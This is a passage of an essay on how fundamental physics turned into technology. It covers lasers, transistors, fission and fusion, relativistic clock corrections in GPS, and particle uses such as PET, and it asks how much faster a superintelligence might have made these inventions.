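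Stimulated emission can amplify light only if more atoms are in the higher energy level than in the lower one, because atoms in the lower level absorb the light. In equilibrium the lower level always has more atoms. For a transition that emits red light, the ratio of higher-level to lower-level atoms (*N*₂/*N*₁) is about 10⁻³¹ at room temperature. Physicists in the 1920s expected atoms to be near equilibrium, so they saw little practical use for the effect.

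Charles Townes and James Gordon got around this in 1954 with the maser, which amplifies microwaves. They used an electric field to separate excited ammonia molecules from the rest and sent them into a metal cavity. Microwaves were easier to start with because each photon carries only about 10⁻⁴ eV and the two levels start out almost equally full.

A visible-light laser needed a stronger way to excite the atoms, and mirrors to send the light back and forth through them. Theodore Maiman put a ruby rod with silvered ends inside a coiled flash lamp and got the laser to work on 16 May 1960. Townes, in *The first laser*, recalls that Arthur Schawlow, who had worked out the theory of the laser with him, had publicly called the transition Maiman used unsuitable because the lowest level would be too hard to empty. Maiman had measured ruby's properties carefully and thought a flash lamp might be enough.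 Other laboratories built copies within weeks.

### Does 30% of the economy rest on quantum mechanics?

Tegmark and Wheeler (2001), in *100 Years of the Quantum*, write that about 30% of US gross national product (GNP) is based on inventions that quantum mechanics made possible. They attribute this to "a recent estimate" without saying whose. *Quantum GDP* (2014), a blog post by a physicist who had often heard the figure but never seen a detailed analysis, suggests 5–10% as a lower bound, based on spending on communications and information technology.

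Lederman and Carrigan (1987) give an itemized estimate of 23% for 1983 in *What Fraction of the U.S. GNP Makes Use of Devices Invented*. They counted all of the instruments industry, 75% of electrical equipment and communications, and half of chemicals, petroleum and utilities. These shares are rough judgements. For trade, finance, services and government, which made up 62% of the total, they assumed the same 23%. They acknowledge that the estimate is rough and advise anyone with a serious purpose to consult an economist.

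Even with perfect data, this method would measure how much of the economy uses quantum devices rather than how much quantum mechanics added to output. That contribution is the difference between actual output and what output would have been without the theory. Without it, power stations would still burn coal and telephone exchanges would still use relays and vacuum tubes, so it makes little sense to credit quantum mechanics with half the income of utilities.

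The method can also give too low a figure. Farming is about 1% of the US economy, but losing it would cost far more than 1%. Lederman and Carrigan themselves say that output would immediately fall to zero if every solid-state device stopped working, and The Christian Science Monitor quoted Lederman in 1988 as attributing almost all of GNP to quantum theory. The contribution is clearly very large, but the method can give either 23% or nearly 100%, so the 30% figure shouldn't be compared with the likely value of a future discovery.

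### Why this discovery was usable

Quantum mechanics describes electrons in ordinary matter, at energies of about an electronvolt. A torch battery gives each electron 1.5 eV, more than silicon's band gap. Electrons also respond strongly to electric fields and light, so engineers could control them with wires and lamps. The phenomena were already occurring in the mineral crystals in people's radios, so nobody had to create them at great expense.

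Classical physics was also badly wrong about ordinary matter. It implied that the electron in a hydrogen atom should spiral into the nucleus almost at once, which Tegmark and Wheeler say underestimates the atom's lifetime by about 40 orders of magnitude. New physics at 10 TeV, by contrast, would typically change chemistry by about one part in 10²⁴. Quantum mechanics is a good precedent for finding laws that correct large errors about ordinary matter, but if Carroll is right, no such errors remain.

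### Could a superintelligence have done it faster?

A superintelligence in 1926 would have had Schrödinger's equation but only the laboratories of the time. Some of the steps to the transistor required new ideas, and others required materials that were not yet available.

| Step | Date | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson's theory of semiconductors | 1931 | Ideas |
| Correct explanation of rectifiers | 1938–39 | Ideas |
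| Silicon 99.999% pure | Second World War | Chemistry and money |
| Bardeen's explanation of the failed amplifier | 1946 | Experiments on surfaces |
| Shockley's theory of the junction transistor | January 1948 | Ideas |
| Working junction transistor | April 1950 | Growing crystals |
| Lilienfeld's effect at an oxide-covered silicon surface | 1959 | Clean surfaces |

The delays due to ideas were long. Pearson and Brattain write that it took about fifteen years for researchers to fully understand Wilson's theory. Researchers usually considered only one of the two types of impurity at a time, though natural crystals nearly always contain both, which Pearson and Brattain call "plain lazy thinking". Most also ignored the scarcer type of charge carrier, such as the holes in n-type material on which the first transistor depended. A superintelligence would probably have avoided these mistakes, and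 might have reached Shockley's design, a thin layer of one type of semiconductor between two layers of the other, within months of Schrödinger's paper.

Purification would have been slower. The basic method is to freeze a melt gradually from one end, which leaves many impurities in the liquid. A good workshop in the 1920s could probably have done this, but someone would still have had to make each batch, measure it and try again. Surfaces would have been harder still, because the number of trapped electrons depends on oxide, moisture and dirt that nobody could have specified in advance.

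Shockley's colleagues took 27 months to make a junction transistor, even though the theory was already complete and they had excellent equipment and some of the purest germanium in the world. Ross estimates that developing transistors for large-scale manufacture took about eight more years. Humidity made early transistors unreliable, and solving that problem completely took almost twenty years. With generous funding, a superintelligence might have had a working transistor by the early 1930s, but cheap and reliable ones would have come considerably later.

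The laser could have come much sooner. Townes asks why nobody had invented it by 1930, when at least some people understood all the necessary physics. Suppliers to jewellers had been making synthetic rubies since the early 1900s, and flash lamps like Maiman's came into use in photography in the 1930s. Finding a ruby of good enough optical quality might have taken some time, but far less than the work on germanium did. Most of the delay seems to have occurred because nobody combined the physics with the available parts. Townes wonders what else "we are blindly missing today", and the laser's delay is good evidence that a superintelligence could find valuable inventions in physics we already know.

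## Nuclear fission and the long wait for fusion power

Fission became a technology much faster than quantum mechanics did. The first reactor came less than four years after the discovery of fission, while the transistor came 21 years after Schrödinger's equation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1932 | James Chadwick identifies the neutron in Cambridge |
| September 1933 | Ernest Rutherford calls atomic power "moonshine"; Leo Szilard thinks of the chain reaction |
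| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann find that neutrons turn uranium into much lighter elements |
| December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team runs the first reactor, in Chicago |
| August 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| June 1954 | A Soviet reactor at Obninsk supplies electricity to a grid |
| October 1956 | Calder Hall in England opens as the first commercial-scale nuclear power station |

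The neutron was new fundamental physics in 1932. Fission was closer to emergent physics, because it is the collective behaviour of over 200 protons and neutrons. Physicists had no proper theory of the strong force until the 1970s, but Fermi's team could work from a few measured numbers instead.

### Why fission was quick

A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it and even a slow one can get in. When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually stretches and splits. Medium-sized nuclei bind their protons and neutrons more tightly than the largest nuclei do, by about 0.9 million electronvolts (MeV) per particle, so the split releases 235 × 0.9 MeV, or about 200 MeV. Burning a carbon atom releases one 50-millionth as much. A uranium atom is about twenty times heavier than a carbon atom, so a kilogram of uranium-235 can replace about 2,500 tonnes of carbon.

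Each split also releases between two and three neutrons on average. If *k* of them split another nucleus, one fission leads to *kⁿ* fissions after *n* generations. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and gives steady heat if *k* equals 1. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and the rest absorbs many neutrons without splitting. But slow neutrons are hundreds of times more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235. Fermi's team therefore placed lumps of uranium among graphite blocks, where neutrons slowed by bouncing off carbon atoms.

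A fission chain reaction doesn't take much engineering. It can run at room temperature in solid materials, on fuel that comes out of mines, and it has even occurred naturally. In 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon had run as natural reactors about two billion years ago, when uranium-235 was more abundant and groundwater slowed the neutrons.

The Second World War also sped up the development of fission, and commercial reactors would probably have taken longer without it. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The two bombs dropped on Japan killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945, and a nuclear arms race followed. Civilian power grew out of the military work. Calder Hall also made plutonium for British weapons, and the first large American power station used a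 design that came from submarine reactors.

The factor of 2.5 million also did not make electricity cheap, because most of the cost of nuclear power comes from building the plant and only a small part from uranium. Fission is now a large industry that supplies about 9% of the world's electricity, but it is far from having replaced coal.

### Rutherford's mistake

Rutherford discovered the nucleus, and Kragh (2012), in *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*, ranks him foremost among the pioneers of the new physics. In 1933 he was as well placed as anyone to judge whether nuclear energy would be useful. At a meeting that September, he warned against looking for power in the transformation of atoms. The report in Nature, quoted by the physics blog Backreaction (2011), called such expectations "the merest moonshine".

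He was talking about experiments like the one in 1932 in which John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them in Rutherford's laboratory. Each split released about 17 MeV, far more than the proton's own energy. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* quotes a newspaper that announced that mankind's electrical power might be "multiplied 160 times", a figure that presumably came from comparing one successful reaction with one proton. But even at 500,000 eV, only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus, so the beam used roughly three million times as much energy as the reactions released. Backreaction considers the remark perfectly reasonable in this context, and nobody has since built a power station that uses the reaction.

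The press made the claim stronger. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), under the heading "A theory exploded", reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. Rutherford knew how much energy the nucleus held. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace.

He wrongly concluded that because one method had failed, all of them would. Physicists had discovered the neutron a year and a half earlier, but they made neutrons by bombarding light elements such as beryllium with other particles. Each neutron took thousands of these particles to produce, so neutrons seemed as wasteful as protons. Nobody knew that a neutron could split uranium, or that the split would release more neutrons.

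Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech and was annoyed. While crossing a street soon afterwards, he realized that an element that absorbed one neutron and gave out two could sustain a chain reaction. He patented the idea but didn't know which element to use, and he spent years on wrong ones, including beryllium and indium. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, to say that secrecy was no longer necessary. Hahn and Strassmann had found the right element that same week. Neither Szilard nor the sceptic who gave the speech had known that this element would work, and both had gone wrong as a result.

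Much of the delay was avoidable. Francis Aston's measurements of atomic masses in the 1920s implied that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy. Uranium also has more neutrons per proton than stable medium-sized elements do, so its fragments would probably have excess neutrons. Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split it, but thought they had made new elements heavier than uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but nobody followed this up.

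A superintelligence with the papers available in 1934 could probably have put these clues together and saved about four years. It would have needed little equipment to test the idea, since Otto Frisch confirmed fission in January 1939 with a small neutron source and a simple detector. But nobody could have calculated the number of neutrons per fission accurately enough to be sure of a chain reaction. Groups in Paris and New York had to measure it, and reactors would have been impossible if the number had been below one.

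This is a warning to anyone who says a discovery will be useless, but Carroll and Wilczek's case is stronger than Rutherford's was. Rutherford knew that ordinary matter held a huge store of energy and doubted that anyone could get at it. Carroll gives reasons to think that no unknown effect of any significant size acts on ordinary matter. The nearest modern equivalent of Rutherford's problem is releasing the energy in matter's mass. Fission releases only about 0.1% of it, and the known forces can't release the rest because they conserve baryon number. A physicist who says nobody will ever release the remaining 99.9% has better evidence than Rutherford had, but is making the same kind of prediction.

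### What makes fusion hard

Physicists produced fusion in the laboratory before they recognized fission. In 1934 Rutherford, Mark Oliphant and Paul Harteck fused nuclei of deuterium, a form of hydrogen with one neutron. By 1939 Hans Bethe had worked out the main reactions that power the stars. The United States tested a fusion weapon in 1952, but no fusion machine has supplied electricity to a grid.

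The easiest fusion reaction combines deuterium with tritium, a form of hydrogen with two neutrons. It produces a helium nucleus with 3.5 MeV and a neutron with 14.1 MeV. Per kilogram of fuel, it releases about four times as much energy as fission. But both nuclei are positively charged, so they repel each other. Firing one at the other with an accelerator doesn't work as a power source, because most of the particles lose their energy to electrons before they fuse. Cockcroft and Walton's experiment would have failed as a power source for much the same reason.

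The solution is to heat all the fuel, so that energy lost by one particle goes to its neighbours. Apart from muon-catalysed fusion, which uses short-lived particles to avoid the need for heat, every serious approach requires temperatures of around 100 million degrees or more. The fuel becomes a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons, and has to stay hot long enough for the nuclei to fuse.

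How long depends on its density. Suppose each cubic metre contains *n* nuclei, half of them deuterium and half tritium, and *n* electrons. Its heat energy is 3*nkT*. If the heat leaks out in a typical time *τ*, the loss per second is 3*nkT*/*τ*. The helium nuclei heat the plasma at a rate of (*n*²/4)⟨*σv*⟩*E*, where *E* is their 3.5 MeV and ⟨*σv*⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature. The neutrons fly out, so they don't help. Ignoring losses to radiation, the plasma keeps itself hot if

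*nτ* ≥ 12*kT* / (⟨*σv*⟩*E*).

When *kT* is 15,000 eV, the right-hand side is about 2 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre. A tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds the plasma with magnets, has a density of about 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, so it must keep its heat for about two seconds. A laser can instead crush a tiny capsule of fuel to such a high density that less than a billionth of a second is enough. This condition is a version of the Lawson criterion, which *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) uses to compare decades of experiments.

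Kim Budil directs Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, home of the National Ignition Facility (NIF), the world's most energetic laser. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), she says the physics of fusion is "very straightforward" but creating the conditions for it is incredibly difficult. Some sixty years ago, her predecessor John Nuckolls predicted that 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough to create those conditions, but it took two million. Nuckolls knew the relevant laws, but with only a pencil and one-dimensional simulations, he could not work out everything a collapsing capsule would do.

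In 1982 physicists were surprised to find that the plasma in a tokamak suddenly starts to hold its heat much better once the heating power is high enough. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that a Swiss group has only now found a reliable way to predict the power required. The forces involved are electric and magnetic, and physicists have had the equations for them since the nineteenth century.

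### Fusion in late 2026

On 5 December 2022, NIF first got more fusion energy out of a capsule than its laser had put in. Its results have improved a lot since then.

| Date | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The figures come from heise online's *National Ignition Facility reports new energy record in nuclear fusion*, the Polish institute IFPiLM's list of shots, and the laboratory's annual report, LLNL (2026). The last two shots used the same target design. LLNL attributes the 70% increase in yield between them, from 5.0 to 8.6 megajoules (MJ), to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser pulse.

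These gains are relative to only the laser light that reaches the target. NIF draws about 300 MJ of electricity for each shot. Turning 8.6 MJ of heat into electricity at 40% efficiency would return 3.4 MJ, about 1% of the electricity used. A plant breaks even when its gain reaches 1/(*η*₁*η*₂), where *η*₁ is the efficiency of the laser and *η*₂ that of the generator. With a 10% efficient laser and a 40% efficient generator, the plant would need a gain of 25 to power itself. The laser would also have to fire several times a second.

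NIF's builders never meant it to do this, since its main purpose is to support American nuclear weapons. It is wearing out even at its present rate. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reports that debris has damaged its optics and that the laboratory has temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 MJ. An upgrade due to start operating in 2032 should raise fusion yields above 30 MJ.

No magnetic machine has reached a gain of 1. The European tokamak JET set the deuterium–tritium record of about 0.67 in 1997. ITER, an international tokamak being built in southern France, is designed to reach 10. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that workers lowered the seventh of its nine sections into place on 25 and 26 November 2026, with less than 5 centimetres of clearance on each side. The last two sections should be in by the second quarter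 of 2027, after which workers must weld all nine into one sealed chamber. The project is about six months ahead of its 2024 schedule, but under that schedule the first deuterium–tritium experiments won't start until 2039. ITER will cost about €22 billion and won't generate electricity.

Private companies promise to be faster. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which raised another $1 billion in July (Proctor, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*), is building a much smaller tokamak, SPARC, near Boston. Stronger superconducting magnets make the smaller size possible. In a late August blog post, the company expected to start operating SPARC "in coming months" (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*). It argues that the design allows for a gain above 10, which leaves a good margin for error in reaching a gain of 1. That is reasonable, though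 the argument comes from the company selling the idea.

Another American company, Helion, has agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028 and is already building the plant. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that the company has begun to hedge on the date. No known law of physics forbids a fusion power station, contrary to what the title of TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) suggests. The obstacle is that nobody has built a machine that makes net electricity, let alone one that runs for years at a competitive price.

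### Knowledge without engineering

Fuel is a problem as well as heat. Tritium decays with a half-life of about 12 years, so there is almost none to mine. A power station would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs neutrons. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and supplies one neutron, and some neutrons will escape, so the plant also needs a material that multiplies them. The neutrons also damage the walls.

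Part of the wait for fusion came from a choice to spend little on it. In 1976 American planners estimated, for several levels of funding, how soon a demonstration reactor could be running. At the lowest level they expected never to get one, and actual spending soon fell below that. Fusion never had a crash program like the Manhattan Project, and it had to compete with coal, gas and fission, which already worked. A determined superintelligence would therefore probably need less time than fusion's ninety-year delay suggests.

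Better thinking could have helped with much of the work on fusion, including Nuckolls's estimate and the forty-year puzzle about tokamak plasmas. A superintelligence might also find a design that avoids ITER's size and cost. It would still have to learn how a reactor wall holds up after years of bombardment by 14 MeV neutrons, and no existing facility can expose materials to enough of these neutrons to test this.

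## General relativity and satellite navigation

General relativity is the usual example of an abstract theory that turned out to be useful. Einstein completed it in 1915 with no technology in mind, and engineers now use it to correct the clocks of the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American network of navigation satellites. According to *Article spotlight* (2026), a newsletter piece from the American Institute of Physics, this correction is often cited in discussions of whether fundamental science matters for technology. Relativity has a large effect on the clocks, but GPS depends on the theory less than Ashby (2003) suggests in *Relativity in the Global Positioning System*, which says that without careful allowance for relativity "the system would not work".

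### Deriving the correction

About thirty GPS satellites circle the Earth at a height of roughly 20,200 kilometres, each carrying atomic clocks. Every satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver works out how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies that time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a clock error of 3 nanoseconds makes the distance wrong by about a metre.

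Two effects make the satellites' clocks disagree with clocks on the ground. Ashby (2006), in *Relativistic Effects in the Global Positioning System*, derives one of them, the effect of gravity, by considering a rocket accelerating at *g* in empty space. A transmitter on the floor sends a signal to a receiver at height *L*. The signal takes a time *L*/*c* to arrive, during which the receiver gains a speed of *gL*/*c*. This motion away from the source lowers the frequency it receives by a fraction *gL*/*c*². Einstein's equivalence principle states that acceleration and gravity are indistinguishable within a small region. The same shift must therefore occur in a tower on the Earth, so a clock at the bottom runs slower than one at the top.

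Gravity weakens with height, so for a satellite *gL* becomes the difference in gravitational potential, the energy needed to lift each kilogram from the ground to the orbit. The satellite's clock runs fast by a fraction

(*GM*/*c*²)(1/*R* − 1/*r*),

where *M* is the Earth's mass, *R* its radius (6,378 kilometres) and *r* the radius of the orbit (26,562 kilometres). *GM*/*c*² is only 4.4 millimetres, and the result is about 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

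The second effect is time dilation. A clock moving at speed *v* runs slow by a fraction of about *v*²/2*c*². The satellites move at 3.9 kilometres per second, which slows their clocks by 8.3 × 10⁻¹¹. Clocks on the equator also move, at 465 metres per second, which reduces the difference slightly.

| Effect on the satellite's clock | Fraction | Per day | Distance light travels in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
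| Weaker gravity | +5.29 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 45.7 microseconds fast | 13.7 km |
| Orbital speed | −0.82 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.1 microseconds slow | 2.1 km |
| Both together | +4.46 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 38.6 microseconds fast | 11.6 km |

Neither step uses the equations that Einstein published in 1915. Kaiser (2026) recounts in *Secret Clocks*, a history of relativity in GPS, that between 1907 and 1911 Einstein derived the effect of gravity on clocks. Ashby's derivation needs only special relativity, the equivalence principle and Newton's formula for the potential. The 1915 equations add a slight delay to signals passing near the Earth, but for GPS this is equivalent to less than 6 centimetres of distance, which ordinary receivers can ignore. *A New Measurement Method for BDS Inter-Satellite Link* includes the delay for the more exacting task of measuring distances between the satellites of BeiDou, China's navigation system.

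### Why positions would not drift by 11 kilometres a day

Kaiser writes that without relativity GPS positions would get worse by more than 11 kilometres a day, and many textbooks give a similar figure. It is correct for the distance to a single satellite as measured with a perfect clock on the ground. But a phone contains a cheap quartz clock, so the receiver has to work out its own clock error along with its position. That makes four unknowns, which is why it needs four satellites. For each satellite *i* it solves

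|**r** − **r***ᵢ*| = *c*(*Tᵢ* − *tᵢ* − *b*),

where **r** is the receiver's position, **r***ᵢ* the satellite's, *tᵢ* the time stamp in the signal, *Tᵢ* the arrival time on the receiver's clock and *b* that clock's error.

If every satellite's clock is ahead by the same amount, *δ*, every time stamp is too large by *δ*, and the equations have the same solution except that *b* is smaller by *δ*. The receiver therefore gets the time wrong, but its position is almost right. The small position error arises because the receiver also uses the time stamps to look up where the satellites are. A satellite moves only 15 centimetres in the 38.6 microseconds that its clock gains each day, so after a month without correction this error would be about 4.5 metres.

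However, the satellites' clocks don't all have exactly the same offset. If the orbits of two satellites differ by 20 kilometres in radius, their clocks drift apart by about 16 nanoseconds a day, or 5 metres of distance. The orbits are also slightly elliptical. When a satellite comes closer to the Earth, it moves faster and is in stronger gravity, and both slow its clock. Ashby's article in the American Physical Society's *Matters of Gravity* (1997) puts the resulting swing at 23 nanoseconds, about 7 metres, for an orbit with an eccentricity of 0.01. These errors don't cancel, since the satellites are at different points in their orbits. Without any corrections, GPS positions would be off by several metres at first and perhaps by a hundred metres after a few weeks. That would ruin a precise system, though much more slowly than is usually claimed. Telephone networks and other systems that take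 the time from GPS would accumulate the full error of 38.6 microseconds a day.

### The satellite with a relativity switch

Physicists had worked out the correction well before the first launch. In 1966 W. J. Cocke of the Aerospace Corporation, an Air Force contractor, calculated that a clock on Mount Everest should run faster than one at sea level by about one part in a trillion. Carroll Alley, a physicist advising the Air Force, applied the same reasoning to the planned satellites and got 445 parts in a trillion. Kaiser reports that Alley found military staff and contractors unsure whether such effects were real. Others accepted the effects but counted gravity twice, once as a slowing of clocks and once as a Doppler shift of the signal.

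The engineers settled the matter with the NTS-2 satellite, launched on 23 June 1977. Whitlock and McCaskill's *NRL GPS Bibliography* describes it as the first operational GPS satellite. NTS-2 carried a device that could lower its clock's output frequency by the predicted amount on command from the ground. Controllers left the device off for about 20 days and compared the satellite's caesium clock with clocks on the ground.

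Ashby gives the prediction as 446.47 parts in 10¹² and the measurement as 442.5, just under 1% lower. In the Naval Research Laboratory's own report, *Stability Analysis of the Cesium Frequency Standard on Board Navigation Technology Satellite*, McCaskill, Buisson and colleagues (1980) used a prediction of 445.0 and found agreement within half a percent. The two predictions differ by roughly the amount that the Earth's rotation and slightly flattened shape contribute. On 3 August the controllers switched on the correction, and the satellite's clock then ran at the same rate as those on the ground.

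### Could engineers have managed without the theory?

The NTS-2 team measured the clock's offset before correcting it. The offset was over a thousand times larger than the clock's own instability, so a team that knew nothing about relativity would have noticed it within hours. It was also nearly constant, so slowing the clock by a fixed amount would correct it.

Satellite operators routinely deal with clock errors that no theory predicts. *Characteristics of Onefold Clocks of GPS, Galileo, BeiDou and GLONASS Systems* reports that individual BeiDou clocks run fast or slow by up to about 4 parts in 10¹¹, or a kilometre of distance a day. *Clock Synchronization and Navigation in the Vicinity of the Earth* explains that the relativity setting GPS clocks get at the factory is only approximate, and that ground stations track the clocks and upload corrections for the remaining error. On newer satellites,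 even the main relativity correction depends partly on measurement. The launch can disturb their rubidium clocks, so according to Ashby, operators measure the rate in orbit and broadcast the correction.

An early mistake supports the same conclusion. Ashby noticed that the designers had left the motion of the ground clocks out of the factory setting, an error equivalent to about 30 metres a day. Nobody changed the specification for eight years, and the system evidently still worked.

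The best argument for the theory is that the offset depends on the orbit. For a circular orbit of radius *a*, it is close to (*GM*/*c*²)(1/*R* − 3/(2*a*)), where *R* is Earth's radius, and it changes sign at *a* = 3*R*/2.

| Orbit | Height | Satellite's clock, per day |
|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | 420 km | 24 microseconds slow |
| Orbit where the effects cancel | about 3,200 km | no difference |
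| GPS | 20,200 km | 39 microseconds fast |
| Geostationary | 35,800 km | 47 microseconds fast |

Engineers who knew nothing of relativity would have seen clocks lose time in low orbits and gain it in high ones, and they would probably have spent a long time looking for hardware faults. The variation in clock rate caused by elliptical orbits would have been even harder to identify, because it repeats once per orbit, as many errors in a satellite's calculated path do. With enough satellites, they could have fitted a formula in height and speed to the data. *Characterizing Periodic Variations of Atomic Frequency Standards via Their Frequency Stability Estimates* shows that analysts now describe periodic clock variations equivalent to only 2.3 metres empirically. But relativity gave the formula for every orbit before the first launch, and it also provides the smaller terms that better clocks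 will need. *A Space-Based Autonomous Timekeeping Method Based on Onboard Atomic Clocks* lists the effects of the Earth's flattening and the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon among these terms.

Special relativity provides a more basic principle, that light travels at the same speed in all directions even though the Earth moves around the Sun at 30 kilometres per second. Receivers rely on this to calculate their distances to the satellites. If light had a fixed speed relative to the Sun instead, those distances could be wrong by 2 kilometres.

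Expertise in relativity was not enough by itself, either. In 1977 Jeffrey Cohen and Harry Moses, two physicists outside the GPS programme, calculated that rotation would leave a chain of orbiting clocks 9 microseconds out of step after one full circuit, 3,000 times what GPS could tolerate. With two colleagues they campaigned for years to convince the Air Force that the system might fail, and one of them warned that a failure could compromise arms negotiations with the Soviet Union. Kaiser reports that two expert panels reviewed the calculation in the mid-1980s and found it correct but irrelevant, because the GPS software does its main calculations in a frame that doesn't rotate with the Earth, where the problem doesn't arise. The critics knew the theory well, but secrecy had kept the details of the system from them.

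So without general relativity, engineers would probably have spent some years confused and launched a few satellites that performed poorly. I would still expect them to have built GPS, using clock corrections they couldn't explain.

### Measuring height with clocks

Most other practical uses of general relativity since 1915 are also corrections to clocks. Clocks at the American standards laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, run fast because of the altitude, so its staff must subtract 15.5 nanoseconds a day to match sea level. *The global positioning system, relativity, and extraterrestrial navigation* (Ashby and Nelson, 2009) treats the GPS procedures as a model for navigation elsewhere in the solar system.

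One emerging technology uses the effect itself to measure height. Clocks run faster higher up, so comparing two clocks reveals their difference in height. Near the ground *gL*/*c*² is only 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ per metre, which is far too small for the clocks on GPS satellites to detect, but optical clocks can detect it. They count the oscillations of laser light tuned to an atom such as strontium, hundreds of trillions per second, whereas a caesium clock counts microwaves at about 9 billion per second. A clock's rate depends on gravitational potential, which also determines which way water flows, so clocks can measure the kind of height that builders of canals and flood defences need. Surveyors now get it by combining satellite positions, measurements of local gravity and long chains of levelling on the ground.

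Stahl, Nosske and colleagues (2026), in *Optical clock network tracks tidal variations of the gravity potential*, compared clocks in Germany, Britain and Italy through optical fibres. The team took one of them, a transportable clock, from Brunswick to Turin. Tides in the oceans and the solid Earth, together with the pull of the Moon and Sun, changed the relative rates of clocks at two sites about 800 kilometres apart by up to 5 parts in 10¹⁸, equivalent to about 5 centimetres of height. The clocks detected this signal within a day. Across all the comparisons, the measured signal was 1.00 ± 0.12 times the predicted size. For fixed differences in height, the best clock measurements are now accurate to a few centimetres, about as good as conventional surveying.

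That is impressive physics, but it does not yet give surveyors a reason to switch. Conventional methods are still accurate enough that physicists use them to check the clocks. In *Test of gravitational redshift by optical clocks at different latitudes* (2026), a German team used levelling and satellite positioning to determine the difference in potential between two institutes, to within the equivalent of 3 or 4 centimetres in height, and then tested Einstein's prediction against it. Clocks also need a very high-quality fibre link, which rules out most places where a survey would be useful. Satellites could remove that limit. *Determination of Physical Height Differences from Time Transfer via the ACES Mission* (2026) estimates that laser links through the atomic clocks on the International Space Station could give heights to within a few decimetres in days and to within centimetres over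 longer periods. The estimate comes from a simulation, because operational data from the laser link are not yet available. The most promising uses are joining up national height systems and monitoring volcanoes, where the ground and the mass beneath it both move.

### A correction to other people's technology

Measuring height with clocks would be a direct application of general relativity, but it is still being demonstrated. GPS depends on rockets, radio and atomic clocks, and the clocks work because of quantum mechanics. Relativity is used only to correct the clocks' readings, so GPS is neither a direct application of the theory nor a spin-off. A superintelligence that read Einstein's paper in 1915 could have derived the correction the same day, but it would have been useless until other physics had produced clocks accurate enough for the correction to matter.

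As instruments improve, a future theory could become useful in the same way only if its corrections were large enough to measure and varied from place to place, as the effect of gravity does. The shift of about one part in 10²⁴ expected from new physics at 10 TeV is a million times too small for the European clock network to detect, and corrections from quantum gravity should be smaller still. Such a shift would also be the same in every strontium atom, so engineers would have unknowingly included it when they calibrated their clocks.

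## Antimatter, muons, neutrinos, heavy quarks and the Higgs boson

Sceptics can point to the many particles discovered since 1932 that industry has hardly used. A useful particle must both last long enough for a machine to use it and interact strongly enough with ordinary matter to have an effect. Few of the newer particles meet both conditions.

| Particle | Discovered | Average lifetime | Distance light travels in that time | Use |
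|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positron | 1932 | Stable until it meets an electron | – | Medical scans |
| Muon | 1936 | 2.2 microseconds | 660 m | Imaging large objects |
| Charged pion | 1947 | 26 nanoseconds | 8 m | Making muons; trials in cancer treatment |
| Antiproton | 1955 | Stable until it meets matter | – | Research |
| Neutrino | 1956 | No known decay | – | Trials in reactor monitoring |
| Particles containing a bottom quark | 1977 | About 1.5 picoseconds | 0.5 mm | None |
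| Higgs boson | 2012 | 1.6 × 10⁻²² seconds | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ m | None |

Positrons and muons are the only particles in the table with established uses outside research, and physicists discovered both before the 1950s, Wilczek's cutoff. Pions came close to having an established use in medicine. From the 1970s to the 1990s, doctors in New Mexico, Vancouver and Switzerland treated hundreds of cancer patients with pion beams, but they stopped after finding no clear advantage over X-rays.

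### Positrons in hospitals

Positron emission tomography (PET) is a direct application of antimatter. A technician injects the patient with a sugar that carries radioactive fluorine-18, and many tumours take up a lot of it because they burn sugar quickly. When a fluorine-18 nucleus decays, it emits a positron, which travels about a millimetre through tissue before it meets an electron. The two annihilate, and their mass becomes two photons of 511,000 eV each, which fly off in almost opposite directions.

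A ring of detectors surrounds the patient. If two of them each register a photon within a few nanoseconds of each other, the annihilation probably happened somewhere on the line between them, and a computer works out the shape of the tumour from millions of such lines. Newer scanners also use the difference in arrival time, Δ*t*, which places the annihilation at a distance of *c*Δ*t*/2 from the middle of the line. Timing accurate to 0.2 nanoseconds narrows the position to about 3 centimetres.

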